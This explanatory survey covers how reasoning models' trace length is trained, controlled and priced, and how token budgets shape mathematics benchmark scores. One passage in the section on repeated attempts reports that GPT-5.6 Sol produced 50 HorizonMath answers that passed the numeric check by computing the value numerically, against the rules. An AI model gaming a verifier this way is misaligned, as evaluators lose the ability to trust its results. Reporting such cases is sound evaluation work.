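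A model generates a trace one token at a time, so a few long traces can delay a whole batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of running to the limit of 65,536 tokens, at least one would do so in 99.97% of batches. Nearly every batch would then take as long as a trace that reaches the limit, even if the average trace was only 10,000 tokens. Later tokens also take more computation. For the small Qwen3 model described in the first section, a forward pass after 64,000 tokens takes about 2.6 times as many multiplications as one after 16,000.

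DeepSeek shortened the wait by having the model draft several tokens ahead and check them together, which produces the same text in fewer passes. It also scored finished attempts while other work continued. Before each update, it sorted the traces by length and packed them into blocks of equal size, so that processors spent less time on the padding added after short traces.

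## Training models to fit trace length to difficulty

A reasoning model could answer "What is 1 plus 2?" with a fraction of the tokens it now uses, but the same cut on a competition problem might lead it to a wrong answer. Researchers therefore try to train models to write little on easy problems and as much as necessary on hard ones. They may penalise length in the reward, put a target length in the prompt, fine-tune on shorter traces, or let the user or the model choose a level of effort. Most report much shorter traces with little loss of accuracy, though part of the reduction often comes from something other than the method under test.

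### A penalty on length

The simplest method takes a little off the reward for every token:

*r* = *c* − λ*L*/*N*

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens, *N* is the maximum length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In an invented example, λ is 0.5 and *N* is 16,000. On an easy problem, the model is right 95% of the time whether it writes 4,000 tokens or 1,000. On a hard problem, it can write 12,000 tokens and be right 10% of the time, or give up after 800 tokens with a wrong answer. The last two columns give the average reward, first with this uniform penalty and then with the penalty multiplied by the problem's pass rate (95% or 10%).

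| Attempt | Tokens | Chance of being right | Uniform penalty | Penalty × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, long | 4,000 | 95% | 0.825 | 0.831 |
| Easy, short | 1,000 | 95% | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Hard, full attempt | 12,000 | 10% | −0.275 | 0.063 |
| Hard, gives up | 800 | 0% | −0.025 | −0.003 |

Both penalties favour the short trace on the easy problem. On the hard problem, the uniform penalty makes giving up the better choice whenever the chance of success is below λ × (12,000 − 800)/*N*, which is 35% here. Multiplying the penalty by the pass rate removes this threshold, because the penalty then shrinks along with the chance of success.

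*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports the effect of a strong uniform length penalty on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The penalty subtracted 0.005 from the reward for each token. After 50 steps of GRPO, answers to GSM8K problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Even so, the average reward on these problems rose from about 0.15 to 0.21.

Weaker penalties can do the same damage more slowly. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness during training. At first, longer attempts were more often wrong, so there was redundant text to remove. The correlation then weakened, and further shortening reduced accuracy, including on competition problems outside the training set. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), accuracy on AIME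 held steady or rose slightly at first but eventually collapsed in every run that went on too long.

A penalty can end up lengthening traces. When *To Think or Not to Think* trained Qwen3-4B with a uniform penalty, the traces first shrank and then grew, mostly because wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect that the penalty damaged the model's ability to finish a solution.

### Scaling the penalty by pass rate

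Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, multiply the penalty by the pass rate, as in the last column of the table. They call this the adaptive length penalty (ALP). The model makes *K* attempts at each problem, and the penalty is

β*L* × max(*p*, 1/*K*)

where β is the price of a token and *p* is the share of the *K* attempts that are correct. The term 1/*K* keeps a small penalty in place when every attempt fails.

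That small penalty may still have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any factor they all share. Suppose four attempts are all wrong and have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whatever the size of the penalty per token, so the model learns to make its wrong attempts shorter. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) avoids the problem by switching the penalty off until the group's accuracy passes a threshold.

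The same division may explain why ALP has any effect. The main model uses a β of 10⁻⁷. If that is the penalty per token, a 16,384-token trace loses at most 0.0016, while a correct answer earns 1. In a group with both right and wrong attempts, a penalty this small hardly matters, but it does when every attempt is right, because the attempts then differ only in length. A uniform penalty of this size would also shorten traces mainly on problems the model always solves.

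Other variants treat wrong attempts differently. In *PACE* (2026), the penalty shrinks towards zero as the pass rate falls. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales the penalty by pass rate only for correct attempts, and applies no penalty until a trace nears the maximum length, so the model gains nothing by giving up early rather than making an attempt of moderate length. Traces that hit the maximum always get the full penalty.

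Xiang and colleagues applied ALP to DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers raised its token limit in stages. On MATH-500, the average length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, length fell from 3,906 to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But the test stopped every trace at 4,096 tokens, which must have cut off most of the original model's attempts at AIME. DeepScaleR had scored 43.1% on AIME 2024 with a higher limit. The comparison shows that ALP helps under a tight limit, but not whether the model would keep that higher score when allowed longer traces.

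It is also unclear whether the training removed mainly redundant text. Traces shrank by about half and the number of repeated phrases fell by 53%, so the new traces were about as repetitive for their length as the old ones. Phrases for checking an answer fell by 66% and phrases for backtracking by 62%, more than the traces' length did.

### Where extra tokens help

All these methods assume that harder problems should get more tokens. *To Think or Not to Think* disputes this because it found that length mattered mainly on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If that is right, a length penalty that weakens as the pass rate falls allows the most tokens on questions where they help least. However, GRPO gives a rare success on a hard problem a large advantage, so the model may still learn from long attempts that seldom succeed now. The study also excluded questions with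 fewer than three correct answers in 64 attempts.

Its own method, CARE, makes no assumption about difficulty. For each question, it sorts 16 attempts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. The reward then favours shorter or longer attempts, depending on which half was more accurate, and ignores length if they tie. The halves tie on every question that the model always solves, so CARE doesn't directly discourage the clearest cases of overthinking.

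The signal is noisy. When the researchers recomputed it from a random eight of the 16 attempts, it matched the full group's preference only about 74% of the time. Two separate groups would probably agree less often.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B over MATH-500 and the AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026 competitions. DAST is an earlier method that adapts trace length to difficulty.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
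|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| GRPO with ALP | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| GRPO with DAST | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| GRPO with CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

CARE used about 38% fewer tokens than the original model, but plain GRPO, which has no length term, already saved 30%. The limit of 6,144 tokens per trace during training probably explains most of that 30%. Compared with plain GRPO, CARE used 11% fewer tokens and gained 2.6 points of accuracy. ALP used 5% fewer tokens than plain GRPO on this model but 9% more on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Xiang and colleagues compared ALP with the original model and other published models, so some of the saving they reported may also come from ordinary training rather than the length term.

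### A target length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, leave the length to the user. They added "Think for *N* tokens" to each training problem, with *N* chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained DeepScaleR with the reward

*r* = *c* − 0.0003 × |*N* − *L*|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3, so giving up early is as expensive as running over. A second version, L1-Max, treats *N* as a maximum and multiplies instead of subtracting:

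*r* = *c* × clip(α(*N* − *L*) + 0.5, 0, 1)

If α is again 0.0003, the reward for a correct answer is 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 at 1,000 tokens under it and 0.2 at 1,000 tokens over it. The reward for a wrong answer is 0 at any length.

Average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. These figures compare the average over a test set with the target, so traces that are too long and too short partly cancel out. The training also improved accuracy with short traces. L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics test sets with about 720 tokens, while an ordinary Qwen model of similar size averaged 41.0% with about 750.

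Without such training, a model may ignore the number. When Huang, Wang and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to keep its answer to 500 tokens in *AdaCtrl* (2026), its traces shrank by only 5% to 12% and still ran to thousands of tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean commercial model trained with both of L1's rewards and with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

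Controlling the length of a trace is different from fitting it to the problem, because someone still has to choose a suitable length for each problem. Xiang and colleagues gave both versions of L1 the same length budget for every question and compared the hardest 30% of questions with the easiest 30%. The original DeepScaleR wrote 2.4 times as much on the hard questions, L1-Max wrote 1.4 times as much, and the exact version of L1 wrote the same amount on both.

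### Fine-tuning on shorter traces

Researchers can change the training examples instead of the reward. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, by Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, combines the two approaches. In one version, the model attempts each training problem eight times and is fine-tuned on only the shortest correct attempt. In the other, it is fine-tuned on traces without the summary that usually precedes the final answer. Both versions then use reinforcement learning, with a penalty equal to the share of the trace that comes after the first correct answer. A 6,000-token trace that reaches the right answer at token 4,000 loses a third of a point.

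The penalty does not apply to wrong attempts, so a model gains nothing by giving up and is not penalized for a mistake it later corrects. It can also search for a long time without penalty, as long as it stops soon after it succeeds. However, a model could lower the penalty by doing its checks before it first writes down the answer.

Averaged over seven test sets, the summary-free version cut Qwen3-8B's output by 28% and lowered its accuracy from 69.9% to 68.7%. It cut Qwen3-32B's output by 40% and lowered its accuracy from 74.8% to 72.2%. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, output fell by 26% with no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct traces alone cut Qwen3-8B's output by only 9%, so most of the reduction came from the reward. Rakotonirina and colleagues noticed that the trained models less often tried a second method to confirm an answer, which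 may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

In *Less is More Tokens*, Waheed, Mitra and colleagues (2025) tried to make the length of training examples proportional to difficulty. GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of about 125,000 problems from 1 to 10 and condensed a long trace for each, with instructions to keep more detail for harder problems. But it cut a larger share of the text from hard problems, removing 79% at difficulty 1 and around 90% at difficulties 7 to 9.

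Fine-tuning a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on these traces barely changed its accuracy on GSM8K (88.0% before, 88.5% after). On AIME, its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 8.4% as its traces shrank from 6,360 tokens to 864. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the condensed trace over the original, raised AIME accuracy to 31.7% but also restored most of the length. The final traces were about 10% shorter on all five test sets, which ranged from grade-school to competition problems, whereas a model that had learned to match length to difficulty would have shortened its traces more on the easier sets.

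### Labelling problems as easy or hard

AdaCtrl, the method of Huang and colleagues, has the model write "[Easy]" or "[Hard]" before it starts to reason. Fine-tuning introduces the tags with 4,000 short solutions to easy problems and 4,000 long DeepSeek-R1 traces for hard ones. In reinforcement learning, an attempt then earns:

- 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one
- 0.5 for the right tag, which is "Easy" if more than 62.5% of the attempts at that problem succeed
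- up to 0.5 for brevity, but only under the "Easy" tag

A model that labels a hard problem easy and quickly writes a wrong answer gains almost 0.5 for brevity but misses the 0.5 for the tag, so giving up doesn't increase its reward here either.

Huang and colleagues report reductions of up to about 90%, the largest being on GSM8K, compared with a model that had learned to write long traces for every problem.

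| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3% | 1,806 | 91.6% | 273 |
| Long examples, then reinforcement learning | 21.3% | 18,779 | 88.9% | 3,897 |
| Short and long examples, then reinforcement learning | 18.3% | 16,912 | 90.7% | 370 |
| AdaCtrl | 21.3% | 16,890 | 91.0% | 349 |

On GSM8K, training on the mixed examples without the tag and brevity rewards achieved nearly all of the reduction in trace length. The original model's traces were even shorter, and it was slightly more accurate. On AIME 2024, AdaCtrl shortened traces by 10%.

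The extra rewards may account for some of AdaCtrl's accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. On MATH-500, AdaCtrl scored 74.0% with both extra rewards, 68.6% without the brevity reward, and 73.0% without either. Differences of a few points between these runs may therefore be noise.

Users can also write the tag themselves. With "[Easy]" on every AIME 2024 problem, the model used about 1,650 tokens and got 14.6% right. With "[Hard]" on GSM8K problems, it used about 2,060 tokens and got 92.6% right.

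### Effort settings in commercial models

Commercial developers offer a similar choice with more levels. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for programmers, lists low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, and two of the newer ones default to medium. The setting is "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model at low effort still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems. A separate parameter sets a hard limit on the combined length of the reasoning and the reply. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises starting at high, because that level already provides most of the gain and the top level often adds little. The same level can produce different amounts of reasoning on different models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5.

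At a given effort level, the model itself adjusts how much it writes. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude may answer a simple factual question with no reasoning trace, especially at low effort.

OpenAI describes much the same arrangement for its models, with levels from none to max, although GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept none. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every level. A hard limit can stop a response before any visible text appears, and the user still pays for the reasoning, so OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Google's setting for Gemini 3 controls the *maximum* depth of reasoning (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*).

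These guides explain how to use the settings but give no figures for how closely trace length follows difficulty within a level. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise users to measure on their own tasks before paying for the highest levels.

### Judging difficulty in advance

AdaCtrl starts each response with a tag that predicts the problem's difficulty, and these predictions improved with training. The model labelled 82% of its AIME 2024 attempts easy at the start of reinforcement learning and 1% at the end. On GSM8K, the share stayed above 99%. However, a model can tell a grade-school problem from a competition problem by its wording, so results within one test set are more informative. On MATH-500, the average response grew from 363 tokens at the lowest of five difficulty levels to 6,257 at the highest.

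Those levels reflect human difficulty, which the probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted much better than they predicted the model's own pass rate. A model that has to choose a level in advance will therefore misjudge some problems, and underestimating a problem's difficulty can greatly reduce accuracy, as the score with "[Easy]" on every AIME problem shows.

*Think in Blocks* (2025) trains the model to make a finer prediction by declaring how many blocks of reasoning it will write. The reward penalises any difference between this number and the actual number. This could discourage the model from continuing when a problem turns out harder than it looked. The Amazon penalty needs no prediction because it only trains the model to stop soon after finding the answer.

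### Harder and larger problems

Savings are usually reported as averages over a test set, which can hide a large loss of accuracy on hard problems. Suppose a test has 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones. After training, the model still gets 95% of the easy ones right and writes 800 tokens for each instead of 2,000. On the hard ones, it writes 10,000 tokens instead of 12,000, and its accuracy falls from 40% to 20%. Over the whole test, the model uses 43% fewer tokens and loses only two points of accuracy, but it solves half as many hard problems.

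Some methods seem to avoid this. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B kept its accuracy at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500. In *Less is More Tokens*, however, fine-tuning alone preserved accuracy on GSM8K but severely reduced it on AIME. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, the uniform penalty cut accuracy by a third on GSM8K and by nearly half on GSM-Hard, which has similar problems with larger numbers.

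The savings also depend on the kind of task. The Amazon researchers trained only on mathematics, and their summary-free version saved 50% on MATH-500 but only 8% on a set of coding problems. On those coding problems, the original model was more accurate than any of the versions trained to produce shorter traces.

The tests of L1, ALP, AdaCtrl, CARE and the Amazon method all use fixed sets of questions, so they can't show whether training has in effect taught the model a fixed limit that larger versions of the same problem would exceed. CARE's results are slightly reassuring. Its training stopped every trace at 6,144 tokens, yet Qwen3-4B then wrote about 8,000 on the competition problems and was more accurate than before. To find out whether such a model keeps writing more when it needs to, researchers would have to test it on problems such as graph reachability, with inputs much larger than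 those in its training.

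## Measuring mathematical ability when scores depend on trace length

A model's score on a mathematics test depends on how many tokens it is allowed to write. A trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer is normally marked wrong, so the same model can get very different scores on the same questions under different limits. Changing the limit can also change which of two models scores higher.

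### How the budget changes the ranking

In an invented test of 100 problems, model A writes short traces and model B writes long ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model's traces are all the same length within a group of problems. These are the results without a token limit.

| Problems | A's tokens per trace | A solves | B's tokens per trace | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 1,000 | 48 | 3,000 | 49 |
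| 30 medium | 3,000 | 18 | 12,000 | 27 |
| 20 hard | 10,000 | 2 | 28,000 | 10 |

A limit turns every longer trace into a wrong answer:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 66% | 49% |
| 16,000 | 68% | 76% |
| 32,000 | 68% | 86% |

Model A leads Model B by 17 points at 4,000 tokens and trails it by 18 points at 32,000. Plotting accuracy against the token budget gives a curve for each model. A's curve rises early and then flattens, while B's rises later and ends higher, so the better choice depends on the token budget.

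If a tester publishes only B's 49%, readers can't tell whether B is unable to solve the other problems or reached the length limit before finishing them. It helps to also publish the share of traces that hit the limit. Here that share is 50%, so B's score without a limit must lie between 49% and 99%.

Another useful figure is the number of tokens written per solved problem, including those written in failed attempts. With 32,000 tokens allowed, A writes 340,000 tokens in total and solves 68 problems, or 5,000 tokens each. B writes 1,070,000 and solves 86, or about 12,400 each. B's 18 additional solutions take 730,000 additional tokens, or about 41,000 each, more than three times its average. But if B's tokens cost a third as much as A's, B is cheaper per solved problem.

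Published scores often differ in several of these conditions at once. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians and run by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI and Epoch AI reported different results for OpenAI's o3 on this benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used more computation per answer, better software around the model, or a different subset of the problems.

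### What a stopped trace is worth

A tester can stop the model mid-trace and make it answer from its reasoning so far, instead of counting the unfinished trace as wrong. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, did this with Qwen3-14B and two GPT-OSS models, mostly on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. They closed the trace at a chosen number of tokens and compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters.

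The scoring method made a large difference. By 512 tokens, Qwen3-14B had finished with a correct answer in 18.2% of its attempts at the MMLU-Pro questions. When the researchers also counted the answers from stopped traces, its accuracy was 59.7%. Much of that accuracy came from knowledge the model already had, because in another run it got 50.4% right with no trace. The trace also contributed, since accuracy rose to 70.8% with 2,048 tokens and 76.6% with 8,192, almost the same as for complete traces. Giving the model a trace from a different question lowered its accuracy by about 18 points.

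Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting four results separately:

- how often the model finishes with a correct answer before the deadline
- how often it is right when stopped at the deadline and made to answer
- how two settings compare on attempts that are unfinished under both
- how much probability the model gives to the correct answer

Their tests of effort settings illustrate why. They stopped a high-effort GPT-OSS trace at the length where a low- or medium-effort trace for the same question had ended. The lower-effort answer was more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points. Most of this advantage seems to come from the lower-effort trace having finished, rather than from better reasoning per token. At a fixed 512 tokens, attempts in which only the lower-effort trace had finished added 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead, while attempts in which neither had finished added between −1.0 and 3.2.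 High effort could still be more accurate when the model had room to finish.

Asking Qwen3-14B to be concise and reach a usable answer early raised its accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points. Part of the gain came from finishing earlier, but among pairs of unfinished attempts the instruction still raised accuracy by 2.7 points, so it also changed the reasoning itself. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Announcing a token limit in the prompt shortened traces by 12% to 17% without a consistent gain in accuracy at the same length. The size of the limit made little difference. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median trace on GPQA-Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

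Comparisons of unfinished attempts need care because the mix of questions changes as attempts finish. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's attempts at GPQA-Diamond were still running, presumably on questions it found hard. Accuracy among the remaining attempts can therefore stay flat or fall as the budget grows, even while accuracy across all questions rises.

At the same length, lower-effort traces were right more often than high-effort ones, but when they were wrong, they more often left the correct option with almost no probability. Between 21% and 36% of the finished lower-effort traces gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand, compared with at most 12% of the stopped high-effort traces.

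Most of these tests were multiple-choice, which makes forced answers easier because the model can always pick a letter. On open-ended mathematics problems, the finished lower-effort traces scored 33.5 to 42 points higher than the stopped high-effort ones. That comparison used only one attempt per problem, but one would expect a larger gap when there are no options to choose from.

### Different models on the same questions

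Models that reach the same score can use very different numbers of tokens. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares accuracy, tokens and cost on 200 questions, and a later version covers models from spring 2026. The table gives results for the 100 mathematics questions, except for cost, which covers all 200.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Tokens per solved question | Cost of full run |
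|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 78% | 3,235 | 4,100 | $9.50 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 80% | 6,723 | 8,400 | $28.20 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 85% | 19,115 | 22,500 | $79.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 11,406 | 14,100 | $37.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 41,964 | 47,700 | $142.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum | 77% | 111,211 | 144,400 | $4.70 |

Over all 200 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate (82.5% and 82.0%), but DeepSeek wrote 26 times as many tokens. It cost half as much to run because its tokens were much cheaper. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to price, but they are a fair guide to how long a user waits if two models write at the same speed.

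As Du and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched its predecessor's overall score (83.0% compared with 84.5%) with a quarter of the tokens. But on mathematics alone it solved seven fewer questions out of 100, so some of the text it left out may have been useful there.

The two GPT-5.5 rows show how quickly the return on extra tokens can fall. Over the full set, medium effort solved 172 questions at about 16 cents each. The highest setting solved eight more, at an additional $6.40 each.

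To rank models by accuracy and length together, Du and colleagues subtract a penalty:

score = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + *T*/10,000)

where *T* is the average number of tokens. GPT-5.5 scores 82.2 at medium effort and 81.6 at the highest. If the 10 in front of the logarithm were 5, the order would reverse, with 84.1 and 85.8. No formula can settle how many tokens a correct answer is worth, so the curve is more informative than the combined score.

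The 26-fold gap is also larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because Du and colleagues first removed questions that nearly all or almost none of the models solved, then kept those on which token counts varied most. They also had the models always choose the most likely token, a setting that makes some open models repeat themselves. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which tested models from mid-2025, found that open-weight models (those anyone can download) generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap can be wider on single questions. On a competition problem about apples on six trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 tokens and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 268.

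Nous Research avoided truncation by choosing questions that models could finish within 30,000 tokens, which excluded harder competition problems. Du and colleagues kept hard questions, and in one of their plots about a quarter of the traces from Google's Gemini 3 Flash end at a limit of about 64,000 tokens. They interpret this as a sign of weaker reasoning. That may be right, but the cutoff makes it impossible to tell how many of those traces would have reached the right answer.

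On very hard tests, most of the tokens a model writes are in failed attempts. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, solved 13. Its successful attempts averaged 18,400 tokens and its failed ones 39,900. Counting the failures, it wrote about 322,000 tokens for each problem solved, and only about 6% of those were in the successful attempt. Kimi K2.6 solved one problem and wrote 6.7 million tokens across all its attempts.

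### One long trace or many attempts

A budget of 32,000 tokens can pay for one long trace or for 32 separate attempts of 1,000 tokens each, which can't build on each other. If a problem has pass rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 5% pass rate on a problem has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. If one correct attempt counts as success, a model that is usually wrong can therefore appear to solve almost everything.

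The high figure is achievable in practice only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random is right on average once in a thousand attempts. Given 1,000 attempts per problem, it would guess correctly at least once on about 63% of the problems without doing any mathematics. Without a way to check the answers, no method of choosing among these guesses, including a majority vote, could score 63%.

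A weak check is also risky. Many HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula, and the program compares the formula's value with a known number to as many as 20 digits. A model can match the number by computing it numerically, without finding a formula, so a second check looks for forbidden operations. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved ten problems properly and produced 50 other solutions that matched the number but broke the rules. More attempts would give a model more chances to pass a check like this without a valid solution.

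The formula also applies to only one problem at a time, so putting a test's average score into it gives too high a result when some problems are much easier than others. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. If every problem had a pass rate of 12.5%, the two runs together should have solved about 11 different problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, they solved eight, because both runs solved four of the same problems.

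The best way to divide a computation budget between revising an answer and starting afresh depends on the difficulty of the problem. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained to revise its own answers. They sorted competition problems into five difficulty levels by the model's pass rate. On easy problems, it was best to use the whole budget to revise one answer. A mixture of fresh starts and revisions worked better on harder problems, and no method made much progress on the hardest ones. When the division was matched to the difficulty, the model needed only about a quarter of the computation to equal the accuracy of simple repeated sampling.

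This makes sense if the first attempt at an easy problem is usually close to right and needs only correction, while a hard problem often needs a different approach. The model predates reasoning models, which revise their work within a single trace, so the exact proportions no longer apply.

### Competition and research tests in late 2026

Competitions were the main test of models' mathematical ability until 2025. That summer, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Tests have since moved to research-level problems, and the best models have nearly saturated some of these tests too.

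GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 31% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch ran that test by hand on the ChatGPT website after time-outs interrupted the automatic version, so a time limit can distort a score much as a token limit does. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and earlier scores are not directly comparable with later ones. On the corrected Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% at maximum effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

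Tests with more room at the top use unpublished or unsolved problems, and several of them publish what each system spent.

| Test | System | Solved | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, single query | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| First Proof, October 2026 | ProofCouncil, many calls to GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| First Proof, October 2026 | A system built on Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |
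| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra, at most $300 per problem | 2 of 68 | About $20,000 |
| HorizonMath | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 13 of 113 | 37,100 tokens per problem |

First Proof (2026) uses problems from mathematicians' own research that have solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts grade the proofs, and a wrong answer costs points, so a system scores higher if it can detect its own failures. ProofCouncil breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and calls the model many times. It solved two more problems than a single query did, at about $926 for each extra problem, compared with $5 per problem for the single query. Part of that money went into improving the citations rather than finding proofs.

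The problems in FrontierMath Erdős are much harder. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the questions Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

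Even this result depends on the $300 cutoff. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and the attempts ran to about $550. One disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude that disproof from the score, so GPT-6 Astra scored two at $300, but it would have scored three at about $550.

They made further attempts at most of the problems, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Because Lean accepts only valid proofs, one successful attempt is enough to show that a problem was solved.

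| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 attempts | |

Repeated attempts helped on only three problems. They were unnecessary for problems 74 and 126 and failed on the other 56. Every solution to those three also cost more than the original $300 limit, so these problems needed longer attempts as well as more of them. The five solutions took over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each.

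The failures don't show that the other problems are out of reach. If a model solves a problem in a third of its attempts, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. By October 29, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes those proofs to an internal model.

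Writing the proof in Lean can take up much of the budget. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof had 18 pages. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. The 3% score on FrontierMath Erdős therefore depends on both finding a proof and formalising it, and a model could find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

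### Searches too large for one trace

The largest results of 2026 came from searches far longer than any single trace. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If every agent worked the whole time, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent.

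The serial depth of this search was much smaller than its total size. If each agent wrote 50 tokens per second, a speed assumed here only for scale, all of them together could have written 158 billion tokens in 88 hours. But a chain of steps that each depend on the last could contain at most 16 million tokens in that time, even if it passed from agent to agent. Agents not extending that chain could explore alternatives or work on separate parts of the proof.

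The length of the search is different from the length of the proof. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's Claude models, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

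The proof had become more than 200 times shorter, although the theorem was as hard as before. The first proof a search finds may include detours and repetition, as a reasoning trace may, so its length is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty. The length of the shortest known proof is a better guide, but it is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible proof. Line counts also depend on how much mathematics the Lean library already contains, as they did for the unit distance proof.

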